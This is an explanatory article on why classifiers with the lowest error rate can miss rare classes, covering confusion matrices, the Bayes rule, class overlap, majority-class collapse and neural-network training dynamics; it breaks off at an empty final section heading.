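# Why the classifier with the lowest error rate can miss the rare classes it was built to detect

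## Error rates, class sizes and a worked example

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each case it receives, such as a photograph of a skin lesion or a record of a network connection, to one of a fixed set of classes. The task is called binary if there are two classes and multiclass if there are more. Most classifiers are trained on cases whose true class is already known. The developers then measure the classifier's performance on a test set, a separate collection of cases not used in training.

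The most familiar measure is the error rate, the fraction of all cases that the classifier labels wrongly. Accuracy is one minus the error rate. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, describes accuracy as an estimate of the probability of a correct prediction, and points out that it therefore depends on how common each class is in the data set. This dependence does little harm when the classes are of similar size. But in the search for rare events, such as fraud or an uncommon disease, one class usually holds nearly all the cases, so a classifier can have a very low error rate while missing most of the events it was built to detect.

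Class sizes in practice can be extremely uneven. Osco (2025), in *Detección de intrusiones en redes mediante algoritmos de aprendizaje automático*, gives the counts for NSL-KDD, a public collection of network connections that researchers use to test intrusion detectors. Its training set contains 125,973 connections, of which 67,343 are normal and 45,927 are denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic. Only 995 are remote-to-local attacks, in which an outsider gains user-level access to a machine, and 52 are user-to-root attacks, in which a user with limited rights takes full control of the machine.

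A class's prevalence is the fraction of all cases that belong to it. For user-to-root attacks here, it is 0.04%. The class with the most cases is the majority class, and any class with few cases is a minority class. Prevalence can differ from one set of data to another. Remote-to-local attacks make up 0.79% of the NSL-KDD training part but 12.8% of its test part, where the compilers included attack types that the training part lacks.

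### Two detectors and 10,000 cases

In an invented example, a test set holds 10,000 cases, of which 9,500 are benign, 300 are events of type A, 150 are type B and 50 are type C. Two detectors each label every case.

A confusion matrix counts the cases by true class (rows) and predicted class (columns). Detector 1 has this one:

| True class | Predicted benign | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C | Total |
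|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 9,490 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9,500 |
| A | 270 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| B | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Detector 2 has this one:

| True class | Predicted benign | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 8,900 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 9,500 |
| A | 45 | 240 | 10 | 5 | 300 |
| B | 25 | 10 | 110 | 5 | 150 |
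| C | 8 | 3 | 4 | 35 | 50 |

Reading along a row shows what became of the cases of one true class. Of the 300 cases of type A, Detector 2 labels 240 correctly, calls 45 benign and takes the other 15 for B or C. Reading down a column shows what a label is worth: Detector 2 uses the label A 553 times, and 300 of those cases are in fact benign. (The layout is a convention. Opitz puts the predictions in the rows, so it pays to check the headings of any published matrix first.)

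The correct labels lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, and every other cell counts errors. Detector 1 has 9,490 + 30 = 9,520 correct labels and 480 errors, an error rate of 4.80%. Detector 2 has 9,285 correct labels and 715 errors, an error rate of 7.15%.

For a single class, sensitivity is the fraction of cases truly in the class that receive its label, which is the diagonal cell divided by the row total. Precision is the fraction of cases given that label that truly belong to the class, which is the diagonal cell divided by the column total. For type A, Detector 2 has a sensitivity of 240/300 = 80% and a precision of 240/553 = 43%. Detector 1 has a sensitivity of 30/300 = 10% and a precision of 30/40 = 75%, so it rarely uses the label A but is usually right when it does. Its precision on B and C is undefined because it never uses those labels, which makes the calculation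 zero divided by zero.

Sensitivity is also called recall, true positive rate and hit rate, and these synonyms cause confusion. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, report that the organizers of three of 138 biomedical image analysis competitions had unknowingly used two versions of the same metric to calculate their rankings.

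Detector 1 has the lower error rate but is much worse at finding every type of event. Its sensitivities for types A, B and C are 10%, 0% and 0%, compared with 80%, 73% and 70% for Detector 2.

### Accuracy as a weighted average

The reason is a short piece of algebra. Let N be the number of cases, nᵢ the number that truly belong to class i, and cᵢ the number of those that the classifier labels correctly. Then

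accuracy = Σ cᵢ / N = Σ (nᵢ / N) × (cᵢ / nᵢ).

The first factor is the prevalence of class i and the second is its sensitivity. Accuracy is therefore the average of the class sensitivities, weighted by prevalence. Powers (2015), in *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation*, states this for two classes and adds that accuracy is also the average of the precisions, weighted by how often the classifier uses each label.

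For the two detectors the sum looks like this, with contributions in percentage points:

| Class | Prevalence | Sensitivity, Detector 1 | Contribution | Sensitivity, Detector 2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 95.0% | 99.9% | 94.90 | 93.7% | 89.00 |
| A | 3.0% | 10.0% | 0.30 | 80.0% | 2.40 |
| B | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.00 | 73.3% | 1.10 |
| C | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.00 | 70.0% | 0.35 |
| Accuracy | | | 95.20 | | 92.85 |

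A class can never contribute more to overall accuracy than its prevalence. Type C makes up 0.5% of the cases, so finding all of them instead of none raises accuracy by half a percentage point if results on the other classes stay the same. Misclassifying fifty more benign cases, about half a percent of the benign class, would cancel that gain. Detector 2 gains 3.55 points of accuracy over Detector 1 on the three kinds of event but loses 5.90 on the benign cases, where its sensitivity is only about six points lower.

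The same arithmetic applies to real results. *Results of the KDD'99 Classifier Learning Contest* (Elkan, 1999) gives the confusion matrices of two entries in a contest to classify 311,029 network connections as normal or as one of four kinds of attack. The winning entry recognised 1,360 of the 16,189 remote-to-local attacks, a sensitivity of 8.4%. A much simpler entry, which gave each connection the label of the most similar training example, recognised 95, or 0.6%. Adding up the diagonals gives overall accuracies of 92.7% and 92.3%. The winner recognised fourteen times as many remote-to-local attacks, but the extra 1,265 added only 0.4 of a percentage point to its accuracy. Recognising all 228 user-to-root attacks in the same data, rather than none, would add 0.07 of a point.

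### The always-majority baseline

An accuracy of 95% means little without a comparison. The natural one is the always-majority baseline, which ignores its input and always predicts the majority class. Its accuracy equals the prevalence of that class. In the constructed example, it labels all 10,000 cases benign, gets the 500 events wrong and has an error rate of 5.00%.

Google's teaching material on accuracy gives the example of a model that classifies 100 tumours, of which 91 are benign and 9 malignant. The model correctly labels 90 of the benign tumours but only one of the malignant ones, so its accuracy is 91%. A model that labelled every tumour benign would have the same accuracy.

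Human experts can be less accurate than the majority-class baseline and still be far more useful. Kubat, Holte and Matwin (1997), in *Learning When Negative Examples Abound*, retell a case from the work of Kononenko and Bratko in which a medical specialist made diagnoses with 64% accuracy while 80% of the examples belonged to the majority class. The specialist could have gained 16 points by giving every patient the most common diagnosis, but would then have misdiagnosed everyone who had something else. Kononenko and Bratko (1991), in *Information-Based Evaluation Criterion for Classifier's Performance*, concluded that a fair criterion should exclude the influence of class probabilities, which can give a completely uninformed classifier a high accuracy. Critics had already raised this objection in 1884 against a set of tornado forecasts.

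Detector 1 has the lowest error rate at 4.80%, followed by the baseline at 5.00% and Detector 2 at 7.15%. But Detector 1 labels 470 of the 500 events benign, while Detector 2 labels 78 of them benign. Detector 2 also raises 600 false alarms on benign cases, which would be too many for some uses, while Detector 1 raises 10. The error rate cannot settle which detector is better, because it counts a missed event and a false alarm as one error each.

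In *Dimension-Specific Imbalance and an Adaptive Hybrid Label Strategy*, Li (2026) compared eleven models that classify students' states of mind from short webcam clips. The model with the highest mean accuracy, 56.7%, had a sensitivity of only 10.9% for confused students and 14.8% for frustrated ones, the lowest of the eleven on the two minority classes Li examined. Li had already built that model into a classroom system because of its mean accuracy.

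Its accuracy on confusion alone was 68.9%. Li's figures imply that about 69.3% of the test clips showed no confusion, so a rule that always answered "not confused" would have done slightly better. Li trained each model only once, so small gaps between the models may be due to chance, but the gap between 10.9% and the least accurate model's 62.2% is unlikely to be. The least accurate model, a logistic regression (a simple linear model) trained with extra weight on the rare classes, did not solve the problem either, because it recognised only 38.1% of the clips without confusion.

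### Complete and partial collapse

Li describes the most accurate model's behaviour as majority-class collapse, in which a classifier gives nearly every case the majority label, so its sensitivity on the minority classes is near zero. Kubat and colleagues had already used the word, writing that performance on the minority class "collapses" when examples of the other class are abundant.

Collapse is complete when the classifier gives every case the majority label. Only one column of its confusion matrix then has nonzero entries, and its error rate equals that of the always-majority baseline. Ahmad and Mehmood (2026), in *The Accuracy Paradox*, found an example in a system that makes six separate yes-or-no predictions about a chemical compound, one for each class of enzyme it might be associated with. For ligases, 2,129 of the 14,096 compounds were positive, but the system predicted no for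 all of them, giving a sensitivity of 0% and an accuracy of 84.9%. Collapse favours the more common label, which can be yes. For transferases, 80% of the compounds were positive, and the system predicted yes for all but one compound.

At lower prevalence, the accuracy of a collapsed classifier is even more misleading. Thiyagarajan and Williams (2025), in *Evaluating MCC for Low-Frequency Cyberattack Detection in Imbalanced Intrusion Detection Data*, tested a range of standard classifiers on 20,000 benign connections and 36 infiltration attacks. Several found none of the attacks but were still about 99.8% accurate. Another found all 36 in the same data, so rarity alone does not make collapse inevitable. The type of model also matters. In *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026), logistic regression predicted only the majority class when there were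 100 majority cases for every minority case. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, still found a few minority cases.

The random forest has partially collapsed. It still predicts some minority labels, but too few to be of much use. With several classes, a classifier may also miss some classes entirely while still detecting others. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) reports an example with skin lesions. After training on data with many wrong labels, one classifier had an accuracy of 68.1% and recognised more than 80% of the cases in two common classes, but its sensitivity was 0% on three rare classes, one of them a cancer. Its balanced accuracy, the plain average of the class sensitivities, was 35.1%.

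Partial collapse is easy to overlook if the only check is whether the classifier predicts more than one class. *Towards Democratising Low-Data Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports 600 evaluations of small image classifiers trained on a few examples per class. The classifier predicted more than one class in every evaluation, but its sensitivity was zero on at least one class in 49 of the 300 evaluations with shorter training and 9 of the 300 with longer training.

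(Minority collapse, a similar term, has a different meaning. In work such as *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) it refers to a neural network's internal representations of several minority classes merging into one.)

Detector 1 shows the partial kind. It labels 9,960 of the 10,000 cases benign and the other 40 type A, and never predicts B or C. Of the 40 type A labels, 30 are right and 10 are wrong, so it gets 20 more cases right than a baseline that labels every case benign. This lowers the error rate from 5.00% to 4.80%.

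## Why making the fewest errors favours the largest class

A classifier with perfect knowledge can behave in much the same way as Detector 1, so this behaviour is not necessarily a sign of poor training. Suppose the developers knew exactly how common each class is and how often each class produces each possible input. They would have nothing left to learn from data, yet choosing labels to make the fewest errors would still favour the majority class. In some problems, it would mean giving every input the majority label.

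### The rule with the lowest expected error

Let x stand for everything the classifier can observe about a case, and P(k | x) for the probability that a case with input x belongs to class k. If the classifier labels the case k, it will be wrong with probability 1 − P(k | x), which is smallest for the most probable class given x. The choice at one input doesn't affect the errors at any other, so choosing the most probable class at every input gives the lowest overall error rate. Bloch (2020), in *Bayes Classifiers*, gives a short proof for any number of classes.

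Statisticians call this the Bayes rule or Bayes classifier. No other classifier that uses the same inputs can have a lower error rate. *Towards Competitive Classifiers for Unbalanced Classification Problems* (Ortigosa-Hernández, Inza and Lozano, 2016) uses it to represent conventional classifiers, because most traditional learning algorithms minimise the error rate or a substitute for it.

The Bayes rule is one decision rule, a step that turns a model's class probabilities into a single label. Carpita and Golia (2023), in *Categorical classifiers in multiclass classification with imbalanced datasets*, point out that researchers have paid much less attention to this step than to estimating the probabilities. The step matters for rare events because the Bayes rule will label a patient healthy even when the model correctly puts the patient's chance of having a rare disease at 30%, far above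 the average.

Bayes' theorem shows how prevalence enters the calculation. Write πₖ for the prevalence of class k, and fₖ(x) for the likelihood of x under class k, meaning how often cases of that class produce the input x (for a continuous measurement, this is a probability density). Then

P(k | x) = πₖ fₖ(x) / Σⱼ πⱼ fⱼ(x).

The denominator is the same for every class, so the rule chooses the class with the largest product πₖ fₖ(x). A minority class k has a larger product than the majority class m only if

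fₖ(x) / fₘ(x) > πₘ / πₖ.

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the input supports k over m. The right side is the prevalence ratio, the number of majority cases for each case of k. As *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes, the likelihood ratio does not depend on prevalence. The same scan can therefore be equally strong evidence of a disease in two hospitals, yet the label that minimises errors can differ if the disease is common in one and rare in the other.

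In the test set of 10,000 cases, the prevalence ratios of benign cases to each rare type are 9,500/300 = 31.7 for type A, 63.3 for type B and 190 for type C. Even an input that is 100 times likelier under type C than under benign is therefore more likely to be benign than type C. If types A and B are ruled out, the probability of type C is about 34%, so labelling the input benign gives the fewest expected errors.

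### When the evidence has a ceiling

Suppose no input is more than 10 times as likely under class k as under the majority class. If the majority class is more than 10 times as common as k, it is the more probable of the two for every input, so the rule with the fewest errors never predicts k. Its sensitivity on k is zero, and more training data would not change this.

In *Severe Class Imbalance*, Drummond and Holte construct a small example with 200 positive cases, 200 negative cases and one attribute that takes three values. The first value occurs in 120 positives and 20 negatives, the second in 60 of each, and the third in 20 positives and 120 negatives. The first value is the best evidence for a positive because it is six times as common among positives as among negatives. Once negatives outnumber positives by six to one, the best possible rule therefore makes as many errors as one that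 always answers "negative".

Detector 2 is another example, if its label is the only thing an observer knows about a case. It gives the label A to 80% of type A cases and to 3.2% of benign cases, so the label is about 25 times likelier for a type A case. The other labels work the same way:

| Label from Detector 2 | Times likelier for that type than for benign | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25.3 | 31.7 |
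| B | 34.8 | 63.3 |
| C | 66.5 | 190.0 |

Because none of the labels is strong enough evidence of an event, an observer who wanted the fewest errors would replace them all with "benign". This would reduce the errors from 715 to 500, but it would also reduce the number of events found from 385 to zero.

Continuous measurements can also have a limit on how strong their evidence gets. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and fatter tails than the normal distribution. Beyond their peaks, two Laplace distributions of the same width fall away at the same rate, so a more extreme measurement is no stronger as evidence. Drummond and Holte plot a pair that overlap enough to give the optimal rule a 20% error rate at equal prevalence. They report that the rule does no better than the always-majority baseline when the majority class outnumbers the minority by about 8 to 1. By calculation, the likelihood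 ratio for this pair never exceeds 6.25, so the rule already assigns every case to the majority class at 6.25 to 1.

### When the evidence has no ceiling

With normal distributions of equal width, the likelihood ratio grows without limit as the measurement becomes more extreme. So some measurements will satisfy the condition however rare the class is, but they may occur in only a few minority cases.

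An example with three classes and one measurement shows the effect. Majority cases have measurements from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and make up 95% of all cases. Type A follows N(2,1) and makes up 4%. Type B follows N(−2,1) and makes up 1%. (These types are separate from those in the 10,000-case test set.)

The density of a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1 is proportional to exp(−(x − μ)²/2). Dividing the density for type A by that for the majority class gives a likelihood ratio of exp(2x − 2), which must exceed 0.95/0.04 = 23.75 for the classifier to choose type A. This requires 2x − 2 to exceed ln 23.75 ≈ 3.17, so x must exceed 2.58. For type B, the likelihood ratio is exp(−2x − 2) and must exceed 95, so x must be below −3.28.

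The cut-off for type A is 0.58 standard deviations above that type's own mean, and 28% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. The cut-off for type B is 1.28 standard deviations beyond its mean, which leaves 10%. Only 0.54% of majority cases fall outside the two cut-offs. Weighting each class's errors by prevalence gives the error rate:

0.95 × 0.0054 + 0.04 × 0.720 + 0.01 × 0.899 = 0.043.

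If the rule instead gives all three classes equal weight, as if they were equally common, the likelihood ratio only has to exceed 1, and the cut-offs move to 1 and −1, halfway between the means. Each cut-off is then one standard deviation from the minority mean, on the side facing the majority, so the sensitivity for both minority classes is 84%. But 31.7% of majority cases now fall outside the cut-offs, and the error rate is 0.95 × 0.317 + 0.05 × 0.159 = 0.309.

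| | Fewest errors | Equal class weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs | −3.28 and 2.58 | −1 and 1 |
| Sensitivity, majority | 99.5% | 68.3% |
| Sensitivity, type A | 28.0% | 84.1% |
| Sensitivity, type B | 10.1% | 84.1% |
| False alarms per 10,000 cases | 51 | 3,014 |
| Events mislabelled per 10,000 cases | 378 | 79 |
| Error rate | 4.3% | 30.9% |

Equal weighting labels 299 more events correctly but raises 2,963 more false alarms, about ten for each extra event. Ortigosa-Hernández and colleagues show that this rule is optimal for a different score, balanced accuracy. It is one of several rules that adjust the probabilities for prevalence.

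The error-minimising rule assigns even the most typical type A case, a measurement of 2, to the majority class. That measurement is 7.4 times as likely under type A as under the majority class, but there are 23.75 majority cases for every type A case, so the probability that it is type A is only 24%.

As the prevalence ratio rises, the cut-off moves further into the tail and sensitivity falls towards zero. Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, give a formula for the sensitivity of any rule that sets a threshold on the likelihood ratio of two normal classes with the same spread. For the error-minimising rule it becomes

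sensitivity = Φ(d/2 − ln(r)/d),

where r is the prevalence ratio, d is the distance between the means in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With d = 2, sensitivity is 84% at equal prevalence, 10% at 100 to 1 and 0.7% at 1,000 to 1.

If the separation between the classes stays the same, the lowest achievable error rate falls as imbalance grows. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* wrongly states that it rises, though the paper correctly proves that minority sensitivity falls with every increase in imbalance. With d = 2, the lowest achievable error rate is 16% at equal prevalence and below 1% at 100 to 1, where even always predicting the majority class is wrong less than 1% of the time. To a developer who watched only the error rate, the detector would seem to improve as it stopped finding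 events.

Sensitivity does not have to fall to zero if some minority cases have inputs that no majority case has. In another version of Drummond and Holte's three-value example, the first value occurs in half the minority cases and in no majority cases. The optimal rule labels that half correctly no matter how rare the minority class becomes.

### A correct answer to the question asked

Collapse can therefore be the best way to minimise errors. Drummond and Holte conclude that better algorithms cannot solve the problem where the classes overlap, since no algorithm can outperform the Bayes rule. They compare a classifier with a baseline that always predicts the majority class, and measure success by the fraction of the baseline's errors that the classifier removes. In the three-class example, the optimal rule lowers the error rate from 5.0% to 4.3%, which removes only 14% of the baseline's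 errors.

They also examine two normally distributed classes. When the classes are equally common, the optimal rule has a 10% error rate and the baseline 50%, so the rule removes 80% of the baseline's errors. It removes about half at a ratio of 10 to 1 and about a quarter at 50 to 1. A practical method that copies the label of the most similar training case removes only about a tenth at 50 to 1, and beyond 100 to 1 it makes more errors than the baseline. A practical classifier can therefore collapse because the classes overlap, because its method falls short of the optimal rule, or both, and its error rate alone does not show which.

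The conclusion depends on treating all errors as equally bad. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) drops the Bayes rule as its reference because the two kinds of error differ in impact. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of an event that occurs once in a million cases. A classifier that minimises errors would predict the event only when the likelihood ratio exceeds about a million. If finding the event is valued at 1,000,000 and a false alarm at −100, the threshold falls to about 100.

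### Why imbalance needs overlap to do harm

The argument also depends on the classes overlapping. If no majority case ever looks like a minority case, the likelihood ratio is infinite for every minority case and exceeds any prevalence ratio. With normal distributions some overlap always remains, but the formula above shows how quickly it stops mattering as the means move apart. The table gives the minority sensitivity of the error-minimising rule:

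| Majority cases per minority case | Means 2 SD apart | Means 4 SD apart | Means 6 SD apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 44% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 10% | 80% | 98.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 61% | 96.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 38% | 92.9% |

Imbalance moves the cut-off by ln(r)/d standard deviations, where r is the ratio of the larger class's prevalence to the smaller's and d is the distance between the class means in standard deviations. In the examples in *A meta-algorithm for classification using random recursive tree ensembles* (2020), going from equal prevalence to 100 to 1 moves the cut-off by 4.6 standard deviations when the means are one standard deviation apart, but by only 1.2 when they are four apart.

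Experiments with trained classifiers have produced the same result. *On the joint-effect of class imbalance and overlap* (Santos, Abreu and colleagues, 2022) reviews two decades of such work, including a 2004 study in which Prati, Batista and Monard varied the distance between two normally distributed clusters. At any level of imbalance, classification was extremely difficult when the clusters had the same centre and gave good results when they were far apart.

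Denil and Trappenberg (2011), in *A Characterization of the Combined Effects of Overlap and Imbalance*, varied class overlap and class imbalance separately and together. They trained support vector machines, which place a boundary between two classes with as wide a margin as possible, on artificial data sets of 25 to 6,400 cases. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity on the minority class. With large training sets, imbalance alone barely lowered the score, even when 95% of the cases belonged to one class. Overlap alone lowered it about as much as it would for an optimal classifier. Together they lowered it by more than the sum of their separate effects, and beyond a certain level of both, more training data did not help.

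Denil and Trappenberg attribute the extra loss to overfitting in the regions where the classes overlap, meaning that the model fits accidents of the training data as if they were real patterns. Overfitting may explain part of the loss, but even the best possible rule would show an interaction between overlap and imbalance. In the table above, going from equal prevalence to 100 to 1 lowers sensitivity by 74 points when the means are two standard deviations apart and by about one point when they are six apart. *Revisiting Data Complexity Metrics Based on Morphology for Overlap and Imbalance* (2020) reports a similar pattern in artificial data, where performance fell more steeply with overlap when the classes were also imbalanced.

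The Bayes rule compares πₖ fₖ(x) with πₘ fₘ(x) at a particular input, so the imbalance that matters is the one among cases that look alike. A class that is rare overall can still be more common there. Santos and colleagues describe experiments by García and colleagues in which the minority class outnumbered the majority class where the two overlapped. The k-nearest-neighbour method, which labels a case by a vote among the most similar training cases, depended more on this local imbalance than on the overall one.

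Having few minority cases is a separate difficulty. Ortigosa-Hernández and colleagues illustrate it with 1,000 majority cases and only 10 minority cases. If the two groups are far apart, a straight line still separates them perfectly. If they overlap, ten cases are too few to show where the boundary should be. In *A Study of the Behavior of Several Methods for Balancing Machine Learning*, which used thirteen real data sets, Batista, Prati and Monard (2004) similarly traced the trouble to having too few minority examples together with complications such as overlap. They found that imbalance did not systematically hinder learning. More data can ease the shortage of examples but cannot remove overlap that is inherent in the measurements.

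How often real classes are separate enough is less certain. Drummond and Holte informally ran a decision-tree program, which sorts cases into groups by a series of tests, on ten public data sets. In six of them, few of the groups contained only one class. Another data set, of chess endgames, split almost entirely into single-class groups, and its error rate stayed very low even under extreme imbalance. Their companion paper, *Learning to Live with False Alarms*, tested the program on three data sets. On each, as the imbalance grew, always predicting the majority class eventually gave a lower error rate than the program did, at a ratio of roughly 4 to 1 for hepatitis cases but only beyond 100 to 1 for voting records. Drummond and Holte acknowledge that some of this may reflect weaknesses in the program, so the results do not directly measure how much the classes inherently overlap.

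### Splitting events into more types

With several event types, the error-minimising rule compares the majority class with each type separately. Suppose a model correctly gives a case a 40% probability of being benign, 25% of being type A, 20% of being type B and 15% of being type C. The case is more likely than not to be an event, but the rule labels it benign because no single type reaches 40%. If the three types were combined into one class, that class would have a probability of 60% and the rule would label the case an event.

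More generally, if all the event types form a single class, the rule flags an input x as an event when the sum of the products πⱼ fⱼ(x) over those types exceeds the product for the majority class. If each type is its own class, the rule flags x only when the largest of those products exceeds the majority product. The sum is never smaller than its largest term, so splitting the event class can shrink the set of flagged inputs but never enlarge it.

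The loss is greatest when the types look alike. Suppose events make up 5% of cases and follow N(2,1), while the majority follows N(0,1). If the events form one class, the rule flags a case only when the likelihood ratio exceeds 19, which puts the cut-off at 2.47 and the sensitivity at 32%. If they are instead split into five types, each with a prevalence of 1% and the same distribution, each type needs a likelihood ratio above 95. The cut-off rises to 3.28, and the rule flags only 10% of events. It also cannot tell the types apart, so it assigns the correct type to only one event in fifty.

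Types that look different from one another lose much less. In the three-class example, types A and B lie on opposite sides of the majority class. Merging them would barely move either cut-off, because hardly any type B cases measure near 2.58 and hardly any type A cases measure near −3.28.

*The Influence of Multiple Classes on Learning Online Classifiers* (2022) tested classifiers on artificial data streams with several minority classes. Adding a third minority class generally lowered the geometric mean of the class sensitivities by about 10%. Overlap between the minority classes and the majority class did more harm than overlap among the minority classes alone.

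Drummond and Holte recommend looking for a broader definition of the event before trying new algorithms. Their example is detecting wheel failures on trains. A railway car has eight wheels, so a failure is more common on a given car than on a given wheel, and predicting failures by car makes the classes less imbalanced. The broader label is useful only if the railway can act on it without knowing which wheel is at fault.

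## How training arrives at the majority answer

Unlike the Bayes rule, a real classifier has to learn from examples. When the data are imbalanced, a neural network often goes through a stage in which it predicts the majority class for every example. Some networks leave this stage within a few passes through the data and others take far longer, so a developer who stops training too soon may keep a model that never predicts the rare classes.

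### The first updates

A neural network computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, which measures how far the probabilities are from the true labels. The usual loss is cross-entropy. For one example it equals −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the true class. Gradient descent finds the direction in which the average loss over the training examples falls fastest, moves the weights a small step that way, and repeats.

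The average counts every example once, so large classes have more influence on each step than small ones. The effect is easiest to see in the output biases, constants that the network adds to the class scores whatever the input. With cross-entropy, one step changes the bias of class k in proportion to

πₖ − qₖ,

where πₖ is the prevalence of the class in the training data and qₖ is the average probability that the network currently gives it.

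Suppose the four-class detector is trained on data with the same class proportions as its test set. An untrained network gives each class a probability of about 25%. The first training step therefore raises the benign bias in proportion to 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, and lowers the biases of types A, B and C in proportion to 0.22, 0.235 and 0.245. This change raises the benign score for every input, including the events.

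If only the biases could change, they would settle where the network gave every input the probabilities 95%, 3%, 1.5% and 0.5%. Benign would then be the most probable label for every case. The losses would be:

| True class | Loss before training | Loss with the same answer for every input |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1.39 | 0.05 |
| A | 1.39 | 3.51 |
| B | 1.39 | 4.20 |
| C | 1.39 | 5.30 |
| Average over all cases | 1.39 | 0.24 |

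The average loss falls by 82%, but the loss on every type of event rises, and the network has learned nothing about how events differ from benign cases.

In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) proved that, under certain symmetry conditions on the data, linear networks with bias terms first learn the best answer that ignores the input. For squared error, this optimal constant solution is the average of the training labels. A bias acts like an input feature that all examples share, which makes it the strongest pattern in the data and the fastest to learn.

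Networks without bias terms can also move towards the constant solution early in training. Rubruck and colleagues observed this in convolutional networks, the standard kind for images, trained on handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. It happened because images of different digits have much in common. When the researchers removed this similarity by placing each digit class in a separate part of a larger image, the tendency disappeared.

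Their main task used labels arranged in a hierarchy rather than one common class and several rare ones, so applying the result to imbalanced data is an inference. The inference is a small step, because when each example belongs to a single class, the average label is the list of class prevalences, in which the majority class has the largest value.

### Competition between the classes

Training can change all the weights in a real network, so the network can start to separate the classes while its biases are still changing. Whether it does depends on how the gradients of the classes combine. In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023) split the loss into one part per class and examined the gradient of each part. They built on a 1993 algorithm by Anand and colleagues, who had noticed that the minority class produces the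 smaller gradient.

With two classes, a small step along the combined gradient lowers the minority loss only if

1 + C cos α > 0,

where α is the angle between the two gradients and C is the length of the majority gradient divided by that of the minority gradient. If the gradients are equally long, the step helps both classes unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Early in training, however, C is roughly proportional to the imbalance ratio. At C = 60 the angle must be less than about 91 degrees, so even a slight conflict between the classes makes the minority loss rise. The minority class starts to improve only when the network fits the majority examples well enough for their gradient to shrink.

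Francazi and colleagues call the result the minority initial drop. In an experiment with 60 majority examples for every minority example, sensitivity on the majority class rose to 100% within the first epoch (one pass through the training data), while sensitivity on the minority class fell to zero. When they divided each class's gradient by its length before adding the two, the drop disappeared. After about 200 epochs, this version had outperformed the best result ordinary gradient descent reached in 3,500.

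That correction worked when each step used the whole training set. But most networks train on small random batches, which may hold very few minority examples. This makes the minority gradient noisy in direction as well as small, and rescaling it does not remove the noise. Filling every batch with equal numbers of examples from each class consistently prevented the drop.

In *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 30 two-class data sets, with between 2 and 129 majority cases for each minority case. They plotted training accuracy separately for each class. Majority accuracy reached at least 99% within three epochs. On most of the data sets, minority accuracy fell to zero in the early epochs and then recovered.

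The exceptions support the earlier point about overlap. One dataset of network attacks had about 100 majority cases per minority case, but its classes were well separated and the model learned both at the same rate. The number of minority examples also seemed to matter. A mammography dataset and an *E. coli* protein dataset had similar imbalance and overlap, yet only the protein data showed the drop. Only seven of the 281 protein cases belonged to the minority class, and batches held at most nine cases, so most batches had no minority case. This is an extreme form of the problem that Francazi and colleagues describe.

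The networks in Mustapha and colleagues' experiments eventually labelled all the training cases correctly, but on the test sets their sensitivity was generally much lower for minority cases than for majority cases. The researchers attribute this to overfitting. Longer training can therefore end a collapse to the majority answer on the training data and still leave a detector that misses many new minority cases.

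### The order in which a network learns distinctions

When there are more than two classes, a network learns some distinctions before others. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small convolutional network on four MNIST digits, with 100 images each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. They recorded the confusion matrix on the training images throughout training.

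By step 40, the network could tell the two common digits apart. By step 150, it could separate common digits from rare ones, and at step 183 it began to distinguish the two rare digits from each other. A network that labelled all 200 common images correctly and all 20 rare ones wrongly would have a training accuracy of 91%, so the later progress could raise overall accuracy by only about 9 percentage points.

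Zhao and Thrampoulidis explain the order with a model simple enough to solve exactly. It gives each training example its own freely adjustable vector, instead of the features a real network would compute from the image, and a matrix converts these vectors into class scores. The loss is squared error. The only data the model uses is a table of labels, with a row for each class and a column for each example.

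A singular value decomposition splits this table into patterns, each with a singular value that measures its size. With two common and two rare classes, there are three patterns, one for each of the distinctions above. During training, each pattern starts close to zero, grows exponentially at a rate proportional to its singular value, and levels off at its final size. The time needed to learn a distinction is therefore inversely proportional to its singular value.

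If each common class has R examples for every one in a rare class, the singular values are in the ratio √R to √((R + 1)/2) to 1. For R = 10, the model and the experiment compare as follows, with the model's times in arbitrary units:

| Distinction | Singular value | Time in the model | Time in the model with reweighting | Step in the real network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two common classes | 3.16 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 40 |
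| Between common and rare classes | 2.35 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 150 |
| Between the two rare classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 183 |

The model correctly predicts the order of learning but underestimates the delay. It predicts that separating common from rare classes takes 1.3 times as long as separating the common classes from each other, but the real network took almost four times as long. The network used cross-entropy and a different training algorithm, so there is no reason to expect exact agreement.

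### What reweighting the loss changes

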